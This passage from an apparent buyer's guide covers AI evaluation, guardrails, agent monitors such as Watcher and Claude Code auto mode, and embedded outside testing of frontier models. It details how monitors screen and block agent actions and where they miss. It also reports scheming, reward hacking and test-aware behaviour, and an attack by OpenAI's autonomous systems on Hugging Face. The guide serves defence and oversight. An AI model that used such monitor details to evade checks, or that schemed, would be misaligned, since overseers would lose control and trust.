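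The same table can help buyers interpret a perfect score. If a chatbot fails none of the test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly three divided by the number of cases.

| Cases | Margin of error at a 90% pass rate | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±3.4 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | ±1.1 points | 0.1% |
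| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | 0.03% |

A chatbot that leaks nothing in 300 test attempts to extract another customer's data could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, if customers and criminals made 100 such attempts a day, it would leak data about once a day on average.

The bank should stop the chatbot from reading any account except the logged-in customer's, and then test that this restriction works. That is much easier than ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 test cases, too many for the bank to write.

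These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. If staff write 30 questions and a language model rewords each one ten times, the bank has 300 messages, but they provide little more evidence than the original 30 would. Even if the test finds no failures, the true failure rate could be close to 10%. A vendor that advertises "10,000 test scenarios" should explain how many are substantially different.

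### Checking the LLM judge

Language models used as judges have biases unrelated to whether an answer is right. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. They also lengthened 23 answers by repeating the content in different words. Two weaker judges each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

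Judge models may also prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. Current models may do better on all these tests, but the bank can check in an afternoon by swapping the order of some answers, padding others and using a second judge from a different developer.

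It should also compare the judge's grades with people's. Two Northmere employees grade 200 of the chatbot's answers and settle their disagreements, and the judge then grades the same answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pass (160 answers) | 152 | 8 |
| Staff fail (40 answers) | 12 | 28 |

The judge's ratings match those of staff on 180 of 200 answers, or 90%, but it passes 12 of the 40 bad ones. Its overall pass rate of 82% is close to the true 80% only because it also fails 8 good answers, which nearly offsets the 12 bad ones it passes.

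They won't cancel out when the chatbot changes. If a new version gets 95% of its answers right, the judge will pass 95% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones, and report a pass rate of about 92%. A real improvement of 15 points will look like one of ten. The bank can correct for this:

True pass rate = (judge's pass rate − share of bad answers it passes) ÷ (share of good answers it passes − share of bad answers it passes)

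For the new version, that is (0.9175 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.95. The correction is rough, because the 30% comes from only 40 bad answers and the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. It also assumes that the new version makes the same kinds of mistake. If the cheaper model starts inventing refund policies, a judge that the bank checked only on wrong fees may pass all of them. Staff should therefore grade a new sample whenever the model changes, and include plenty of bad answers.

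### Repeating the test after a change

The bank should test the old and new versions on the same cases, so that it can compare them on only the cases where their results differ. Suppose the old version passes 360 of 400 cases and the new one passes 372. If each version had been tested on different cases, a gap that large could easily be due to chance. But suppose they were tested on the same cases, and the new version passed 20 that the old one failed and failed eight that the old one passed. If the change had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably better on these cases.

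Someone should still read the eight failures. If seven are just clumsy wording, but in the eighth a customer reported fraud and got an answer about opening hours, the bank shouldn't launch. An average score wouldn't show this, so the bank set a separate pass mark for each kind of failure.

A chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time. Running the old version twice shows how many cases change from pass to fail with no change to the software. If 25 of 400 cases do, the 28 changed results in the comparison are much weaker evidence of a real difference between the versions, and the bank should run each case several times before deciding.

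At 3p for each answer and grade, a full run costs £12, so the bank can afford one after every change to the model, the instructions or the price list. When the price list changes, staff have to update the correct answers before running the test, or it will fail a chatbot for quoting the new fee.

A spreadsheet and free software are enough for one chatbot and one engineer. Paid software is more useful when several teams share test cases, or when the bank wants to grade a sample of live conversations every day. Northmere could compare products by using each one to run the same test cases on a copy of the chatbot with last year's price list. A good product should clearly show within minutes which answers became wrong, and let the bank export everything afterwards.

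### When a model developer buys the test

Promptfoo, the free software that Northmere chooses, may soon belong to OpenAI, whose models Northmere wants to compare. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy the company that makes it, subject to the usual closing conditions. According to the announcement, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the price. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. It promised to keep developing the open-source version, but made no commitment about support for competitors' models.

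The purchase may well improve security tests for customers of Frontier, who would otherwise have to buy them separately or do without. The open-source code also gives some protection, since anyone can inspect it or continue developing an older version. But smaller decisions could still benefit OpenAI's models without anyone falsifying a result. For example, OpenAI could add support for its own new models first, or make one of them the default judge, which might then favour answers written in its own style.

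A supplier's ownership can affect its customers even if its tests stay fair. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy neptune.ai, which made software for tracking how a model develops during training (OpenAI, 2025). Neptune then told its other customers that it would end their service. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. AI developers send such suppliers examples of what their models do badly, which they wouldn't want a competitor to see.

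A bank's test cases may contain customers' words and descriptions of known weaknesses, though it has less to hide from OpenAI than Google has from Meta. The bank should find out whether the cases leave its servers and whether the software's owner may train models on them, which would also make the test unreliable. It can keep the cases, correct answers and staff grades in plain files that any program can read. If the software's owner also makes one of the models being compared, the bank can check whether the result depends on who did the grading by using a judge model from another developer and having staff grade 50 answers.

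## Buying guardrails and agent monitors

Tests before launch can't cover everything customers will type or an AI agent will try to do. Guardrails and agent monitors check a system while it runs and can stop a harmful reply or action before it takes effect. Buyers often underestimate how much work follows installation. A company with busy agents could need four people to review the alerts from a free monitor.

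### Why security departments pay

Gartner expects companies to spend nearly twice as much on AI application security as on governance platforms in 2026. Two explanations seem likely. An audit or a questionnaire finds problems that someone then has to fix, while a guardrail can prevent some of them immediately. Security departments also have budgets for similar products, such as network firewalls, though Gartner doesn't say which departments pay. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) compares its monitor, Watcher, to software that manages company laptops and watches them for attacks. A security manager can probably fit such a product into an existing budget more easily than an interpretability tool.

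Investors still fund new sellers. In early September 2026, Lasso Security announced a $30 million round for its guardrails and other security products, according to the Agent Security Index. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes a company that checks the plugins an agent uses for malicious instructions and excessive permissions.

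### From a customer's message to a decision

Suppose Northmere Bank, the invented bank from earlier, lets its chatbot refund fees. An input filter checks each customer's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. Check Point AI Guardrails can check both the message and the reply in one request. The bank's software sends the conversation, including the draft reply, and the product returns a flag if it finds a problem. The bank has to program the response to a flag, such as blocking the reply or warning the customer.

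Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* recommends checking every exchange after the model has drafted its reply. By then, the supplier of a rented model has already received the user's message, so a bank that wants to keep personal details from the supplier also needs to check messages before sending them.

The next part is a limit on which tools the agent may use. Northmere might let the chatbot look up fees and refund up to £50, but not change a customer's address. The payment system should enforce the £50 limit, because a model might not follow a written instruction. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on agents will exploit weak access controls and prompt injection (instructions planted in material an agent reads). The bank should therefore set these limits before it pays for a filter.

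A log records every action, who requested it and whether the system allowed it. If the chatbot makes a wrong refund, the bank can search the log for others like it. The system also alerts staff to anything suspicious. It can automatically refuse every refund above £50 and leave less clear cases, such as a customer's third £45 refund in a month, for an employee to decide.

### How Watcher checks a coding agent

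Coding agents run commands and change files, often with the same access as the engineer who started them. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* explains how Watcher checks these actions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Watcher's fixed rules approve or reject 55% of actions, and by default they approve any that only read files. A cheap language model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a more capable model. This second model scores each action from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic), and the default threshold for stopping an action is 6. Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000. It can give the agent the reason, so the agent can try something else, or leave the decision to the engineer.

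Other monitors review whole sessions in the background. Apollo Research's *Watcher* says these monitors look for patterns no single action would reveal, such as an agent drifting from its task. They can use slower, more capable models because nobody is waiting for the result.

In Apollo's tests, Watcher caught 92.9% of the most serious failures and blocked no harmless actions. It added 3–5% to the cost of running the agents and 6–8% to the time they took. A cheaper setting caught 88.4%. Apollo inserted the failures into real coding sessions and chose the models and thresholds that did best on these tests, so customers should expect somewhat worse results on their own work.

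### When to block

Whether a monitor should block an action or only raise an alert depends mainly on whether someone can undo the harm. Nobody can take back private data once an agent has posted it publicly, so a monitor has to block the post. A security flaw in new code can wait until engineers review the code before release.

Blocking also stops some harmless messages. Check Point says its customers typically see a false positive rate below 0.5% after it has calibrated the product to their data. Lakera, the product's original maker, gives a target of about 0.1% in its guide to trials. Northmere's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, so it would block about 50 harmless ones a day at a rate of 0.5%, or about 10 at 0.1%.

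Check Point warns that its default policy is too strict for most live products and that small or untuned trials aren't representative. The warning is reasonable, but a seller could use it to explain away any bad result. The bank should agree in advance how much tuning the vendor may do, then run the deciding test on messages the vendor hasn't seen. Check Point's "Detect" mode makes this easier because it logs what the product would have flagged but doesn't block anyone.

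Thorough checks take longer. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* allows 50 to 200 milliseconds for checks on a live system. Watcher takes up to two seconds to check most safe actions. That delay matters less to an engineer whose agent works for an hour than to a customer waiting for a reply.

The bank also has to decide how to filter chatbots that display replies word by word. It can check each sentence before showing it, which adds a delay, or show the text at once and remove it if the filter flags it. Checking incomplete sentences can also cause false alarms. In Check Point's example, a filter flags a partial sentence ending in "I like to kill" but passes it once the next word, "time", appears.

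The bank also has to decide what happens if the filter stops working. Splunk recommends stopping traffic if the failed filter was removing personal data, but letting it through if the filter was only adjusting tone.

### A separate product or the provider's filter

Claude Code has its own filter, called auto mode. Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and file changes, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says people stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says users approve 97% of these requests.

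Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which Anthropic replaced a routine request with a dangerous one partway through a coding session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time and auto mode caught it 89% of the time. Anthropic makes auto mode and designed the test, so 89% may be optimistic, but the testers' low rate is a reason for concern at any company that relies on engineers to approve each step.

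The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's earlier results for auto mode, which works in two stages. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of artificial data leaks that were missed from 1.8% to 5.7%. Auto mode also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

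Results can be far worse on other work. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on four kinds of maintenance task, such as restarting services. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed. The test used an older model and deliberately varied how specific the instructions were, so its miss rate doesn't predict the rate on ordinary work, but the result is a good reason for buyers to test a filter on their own tasks.

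Customers don't have to buy the provider's filter separately, and cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer similar ones for chatbots. Apollo argues that a separate product lets a company apply the same rules to agents from several developers and stop engineers from changing them. These are good reasons for a company with hundreds of engineers, but not for one with five engineers who all use the same agent.

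Apollo also says that models from different developers have different blind spots, so a monitor shouldn't depend on the same developer as the agent. Watcher's default settings only partly follow this advice. An OpenAI model does the first screening, but an Anthropic model makes the final decision, even when the agent is Claude Code. Customers can choose another model.

Published tests show that determined attackers can defeat such filters. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) links to a test that revealed vulnerabilities in OpenAI's built-in monitor. Northmere therefore still needs the £50 limit in its payment system, whichever filter it buys.

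### Who reviews 2,000 alerts a week

*Apollo x Tailscale* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that human attention becomes the bottleneck when a company moves from one agent to hundreds. Suppose Northmere has 400 engineers, and each engineer's agents take 5,000 actions a week. If the monitor flags 0.1% of those actions and a person reviews every alert, Northmere's staff must review 2,000 alerts a week.

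- Actions: 400 × 5,000 = 2,000,000 a week
- Alerts: 0.1% of 2,000,000 = 2,000 a week
- Review time: 2,000 × 5 minutes = about 167 hours a week
- Staff: 167 ÷ 40 = about four full-time reviewers

At £50,000 a year each, the four reviewers would cost about £200,000 a year, excluding cover for holidays and sickness. That is also roughly the cost of keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week. If the reviewers work only office hours, an agent that raises an alert at midnight has to wait until morning or continue without approval.

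Small changes in the flag rate greatly affect how many reviewers the bank needs. If the monitor flagged 0.4% of actions, the bank would need about 17. A vendor's promise of "under 1%" is too vague for staffing plans, since 1% would mean 20,000 alerts a week.

Most of the alerts would also be false, because so few actions are dangerous. Reviewers who dismiss false alerts all day may start dismissing real ones too. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught only about 5% of the dangerous ones. The bank can check its reviewers by occasionally adding a test alert with a known answer.

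It can also reduce the number of alerts that people see. If the monitor automatically rejected 1,600 of the 2,000 actions and told the agents why, reviewing the other 400 would take about 33 hours, less than one full-time job. The agents would abandon some legitimate work or find a slower way to do it, so someone should still read a sample of the automatic rejections.

### What to measure once it is running

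Blocked actions are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of how well a filter works. At one customer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, about 10% of session transcripts included a blocked action. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the filter is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct. Four other measures are more useful.

The first is how many legitimate requests the product blocks. Northmere can estimate this by reading a random sample of blocked messages every week. Complaints alone would give too low a figure, because some customers leave without complaining.

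The bank should also measure delay, especially for the slowest requests. If a filter takes 0.1 seconds for 95 of 100 messages and three seconds for the other five, the average is only about a quarter of a second, but customers notice a wait on one message in 20.

The bank can record whether each alert led someone to stop or change something. If a rule's last 200 alerts led to nothing, the bank should narrow the rule or stop sending its alerts to people. It might keep a rule that is right once in 200 alerts if that one alert prevented a serious data leak.

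Finally, the bank can estimate what the monitor misses by using incidents found by other means. Suppose complaints and code reviews uncover 12 incidents in a year, and the log shows that the monitor flagged nine of them. The monitor is catching roughly 75% of incidents, although with only 12 to count, the true figure could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The bank should leave out any incident that staff found because of an alert, since the monitor caught all of those.

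### When a larger company buys the vendor

Large security companies have bought several of the best-known guardrail startups. Cisco completed its purchase of Robust Intelligence in September 2024 (Cisco, *Fortifying the future of security for AI*, 2024). In July 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it had bought Protect AI and would build its technology into a larger product, Prisma AIRS. Check Point (2025) agreed to buy Lakera that September and has since completed the deal. Neither Palo Alto Networks nor Check Point disclosed what it paid. Constellation Research's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Protect AI, aims to secure AI ecosystems* (2025) cites an estimate of about $500 million for Protect AI, and CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives an estimate of $300 million for Lakera.

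The Agent Security Index marks 28 of its 102 tools as acquired or owned by a parent company. Of the 17 it lists as firewalls and guardrails, only three don't come from a larger company, and one of those has had no code updates since January 2024. Gartner expects more acquisitions, especially in application security and usage control, which many startups are entering.

A new owner can be good for customers, since it may have more money and support staff than a startup. Lakera's guardrail is still on sale under its new name. But LLM Guard, a free set of filters from Protect AI, had its last release in May 2025 and is no longer maintained, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. Protect AI's sale may not be the reason, because free projects often end. The licence lets anyone continue the work, but companies that relied on LLM Guard now have to maintain it themselves or switch to another tool.

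### Contract terms for continuity

Palo Alto Networks' *End-of-Life Policy* is a useful starting point for a contract. For most cloud services, the company promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to give six months' notice before it ends sales. It will keep the service running until each customer's subscription ends, then help with migration for another six months.

The policy has different terms for some QRadar products, which Palo Alto Networks acquired from IBM and which companies use to collect and search security logs. It set closing dates for these products in April and August 2026, and offered eligible customers free migration to Palo Alto Networks' own products for the rest of their subscriptions. These customers may have been happy with the replacement, but they weren't covered by the policy's general promise to run the original service until their subscription ended. A customer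 should therefore put the terms it needs in its own contract and make them binding on any company that takes over the vendor.

For a guardrail or monitor, Northmere could ask for the following:

- The vendor tells the bank within 30 days if another company buys it, and the bank may then leave without a penalty. If the bank has paid £120,000 for two years and leaves after 15 months, it gets £45,000 back.
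- The service runs until the end of the term, with at least six months' notice before it closes. Lakera says a full trial takes two to four weeks, so six months should be enough to choose, test and install a replacement.
- If the owner moves the bank to another product, the new product must first pass the same test as the old one, at the same price. Otherwise the bank may leave with a refund.
- The product keeps working with models from other developers. This matters most if the new owner also sells AI models.
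- The bank can export its logs, rules and thresholds at any time in a format that other software can read. The vendor's new owner may not use the bank's logs for other purposes without permission.

A small customer may not get all of these. The right to export is probably the easiest to get, and the bank can test it during the trial by loading an exported log into another program.

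## Commissioning outside tests of frontier models

Only a few companies buy outside tests of frontier models. In 2026 some testers gained access to training records and unreleased models, which outsiders had rarely seen. But developers still decide what testers can examine, and they can have evidence removed from the testers' reports. Northmere Bank, the invented bank, would never order such a test, but it might rely on one when choosing a model to rent.

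### Who sells the tests, and who takes payment

The suppliers include companies and nonprofits. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much work models can do by themselves and tests whether a developer's controls would catch one that misbehaved. Transluce, also a nonprofit, studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Irregular tests what models can do in computer security, and Gray Swan runs contests in which outsiders try to break models' safeguards.

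Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing harmful material online and now uses that experience to test AI models by attacking them before their release. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reports that its customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere. Alice's chief executive, citing confidentiality, wouldn't tell Bloomberg which models it had tested. The company raised $140 million in August 2026, bringing its total funding to $280 million. Its announcement gave no valuation, but the chief executive told Bloomberg that the round valued Alice at close to $1 billion, while Israeli news outlets reported $700 million to $800 million. Alice also helps ordinary companies test their own AI products, so investors' interest in it is a poor guide to how much frontier developers spend on outside tests.

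OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or credits for using its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. Transluce is taking no fee for its current work at OpenAI. METR has traditionally accepted free access and computing credits from developers, but no fees. Alice and Irregular are businesses that charge for their work.

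A tester that refuses a fee avoids one conflict of interest that affects auditors paid by the companies they audit, but it still depends on the developer for access. Transluce hopes to carry out a larger assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, and the two have not settled the details, so Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even without a fee.

Somebody also has to pay the testers. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months of work. At an assumed $25,000 per person-month for salary and overheads, the staff alone cost $600,000. A nonprofit that refuses developers' money needs donors to cover such sums, and those donors may also have views about AI.

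### Apollo becomes a company

In January 2026 Apollo left the charity that had been its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) gave two main reasons. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It also thought safety tools needed work on a much larger scale, which investors could fund. A separate team would develop products, starting with the agent monitor that became Watcher.

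The investment firm 50Y led the first funding round. Juniper Ventures, which produced the forecast of a $276 billion market by 2030, also invested. Apollo bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Philanthropy still pays for some of its research and governance work.

To protect its original purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of AI's future. The other directors could outvote the mission directors by two to one on the three-seat board Apollo had in January, and by four to two on a board of six, unless other rules gave the mission directors a veto. Apollo said in January that it was still working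 on further safeguards.

The change gives Apollo new interests that readers of its reports should know about. Watcher relies on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Apollo has a commercial reason to avoid a quarrel with either. However, a report that agents deceive their users could help sell Watcher. These interests don't show that any particular finding is biased, but a report on a developer should state what Apollo buys from that developer and sells to it.

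### Why testers wanted to work inside the developer

Outsiders used to test models mainly when they were nearly finished, shortly before release. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research reported on tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

Even a thorough test just before release would miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A developer's own staff may use a dangerous model for months before the public can. The risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so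 Apollo argues that a test of the final model couldn't have caught it.

METR had already tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, along with information about how the developers used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

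In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, leading developers promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this pledge on 12 September. These evaluators are called embedded because they work inside the developer's offices and systems.

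### Four arrangements at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and some of the testers have published their own accounts. The four arrangements differ so much that the term "embedded assessment" gives little idea of what a customer of OpenAI can learn from one.

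| Tester | Question | Scope and access | Most important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect this? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI can have supporting evidence redacted |
| Goodfire | What goes wrong inside a model during training, and how can OpenAI fix it? | Interpretability researchers who study model internals with Goodfire's platform | OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers |
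| METR | Which kinds of misbehaviour did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss? | Saved versions of one model, records of its work and alerts from its monitors | The first phase covers a single training run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests measure deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks with a few models, selected tests and many transcripts | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

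Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to work against OpenAI, that demanding tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as "scoped", meaning limited to what the two sides agreed.

No amount of harmless activity can prove the third claim, though one clear attempt would disprove it. Even if Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, about 30 in every 100,000 sessions could still contain one. The real number could be higher, because a model that works covertly may leave nothing suspicious to notice.

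METR has the most freedom in choosing what to look for. Within the agreed access, it sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it learns more. It will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would test whether OpenAI's monitors work.

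Transluce will mainly check OpenAI's tests rather than repeat them, though it may also run some of its own. One subject of the checks is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring, without doing the task. A faulty test can make such a model look good, so this work could show whether OpenAI's published safety scores are reliable.

Goodfire's findings, by contrast, go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI may be right to buy it, and it is a good example of demand for the result, since the main readers can fix the problem. But it isn't an independent check on OpenAI, which had also explored acquiring Goodfire.

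### What the testers may publish

The new terms are better than those OpenAI published a year earlier. In the sample contracts from 2025, a tester needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included an unreleased model's outputs and the contract's terms. A tester who found a problem could therefore have been unable to describe it or say which clause prevented them from doing so.

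Apollo will now publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights. Transluce controls the text of its report, and if OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce will publish the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions.

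Redaction can still remove facts that readers need. Suppose a tester makes 50 hidden attempts to get past a monitor. If the monitor misses two, it is working fairly well, and if it misses 40, it is nearly useless. Without the numbers, either result could be reported as "missed some attempts". Contracts could prevent this by letting OpenAI hide how an attack works but not how often it succeeds.

The rules on conversations with staff could have a similar effect. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But if a team skipped a test, an employee's account may be the only evidence, and Apollo could then publish it only if OpenAI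 confirmed its own failure.

Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such a model. If that model deceived its users more often than the released ones, Transluce couldn't include that in the public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions to it. This is a real safeguard, but outsiders can't see whether the committee acts on what it reads.

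OpenAI may also want to fix problems before anyone reads about them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time for these fixes. A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense when the report finds that the company ignored its own procedure, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

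### A first step or a retreat

OpenAI's main defence is that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. An OpenAI manager called the access "deep" and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI also has good reasons for some limits, since a stolen model or training method could be very valuable to a competitor.

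Critics object most to the limits on what assessors can learn from staff. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders to find their blind spots. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably make an employee with a complaint hesitate to approach them.

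Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the four testers are credible. But he argues that it falls well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as meeting commitments under the White House Accord, a separate agreement, and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz says this looks like a retreat, though he hopes he is wrong.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than it seems. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI describes the work as a first phase. They disagree mainly about whether more access will follow. Transluce's planned second assessment, with broader access, is evidence that it will, but OpenAI has not publicly committed to a date that customers could hold it to.

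Two other pieces of evidence point the other way. In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise and worried that it would use their dismissal to justify giving outside testers less access. They deny leaking information and say they followed the company's rules as they understood them. They have an interest in the dispute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. Even so, colleagues who no longer know which conversations with outsiders are safe may tell the assessors less.

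On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assessment. The limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against their users or whether safeguards would detect it. A report of "no definitive finding" would then reflect Apollo's limited access and wouldn't mean the models had passed.

### Grading the contracts

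*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves.

- AAL-1 is the best that AI auditors did when the paper appeared in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly judge only a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
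- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

None of the four arrangements seems to reach AAL-2. Apollo's comes closest, because it covers training, testing and internal use and draws on several kinds of evidence. But OpenAI selects much of that evidence, and the work doesn't cover other company-wide risks, such as the theft of a model. METR can choose what to examine in a large body of records, but in the first phase those records come from one training run. Transluce's pilot fits AAL-1, since it examines selected tests and a few models. Goodfire's work doesn't belong on the scale, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

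These rough grades apply to the announced terms, and a tester could do better or worse in practice. Contributors to the paper behind the scale include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, which would all gain from more demand for audits. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and the testers' own contracts don't score especially well on it.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out the minimum conditions testers should work under, but does not address how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Transluce will use it to document the conditions at OpenAI in its final report. Documenting conditions this way lets readers compare reports on points that a summary of findings often leaves out, such as who paid, who chose the staff and what the developer refused to share.

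Transluce's contract has the strongest terms on payment and on disclosure of refused requests, but weak terms on unreleased models. Apollo has more time and a wider scope, and it secured the right to explain its limits in public. Both depend on OpenAI's decisions about access. OpenAI must also approve Transluce's staff, though it may screen them only for problems such as security and conflicts of interest. METR's freedom to set priorities is valuable because it lets METR look for failures that OpenAI never thought to test. Goodfire's contract would be poor as an audit, but it might suit a developer that wants help with training.

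None of these conditions would make a developer act on a bad result. Apollo warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. A contract could require the developer to answer every recommendation in writing. OpenAI did something similar when it planned to release its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and alter. It asked outside experts to review its method for estimating how dangerous an altered version could be, then published which of their suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

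### What could make outside tests compulsory

All of these tests are voluntary, so a developer can narrow one or decline to repeat it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give testers more time.

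David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection has some force, because a compulsory $600,000 assessment would be a trivial expense for Anthropic, which is worth over a trillion dollars, but a large one for a startup. However, the plan is aimed at frontier developers, and any company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. The power to block training is a greater threat to newcomers than the cost of testing, since a regulator might trust a familiar company more readily.

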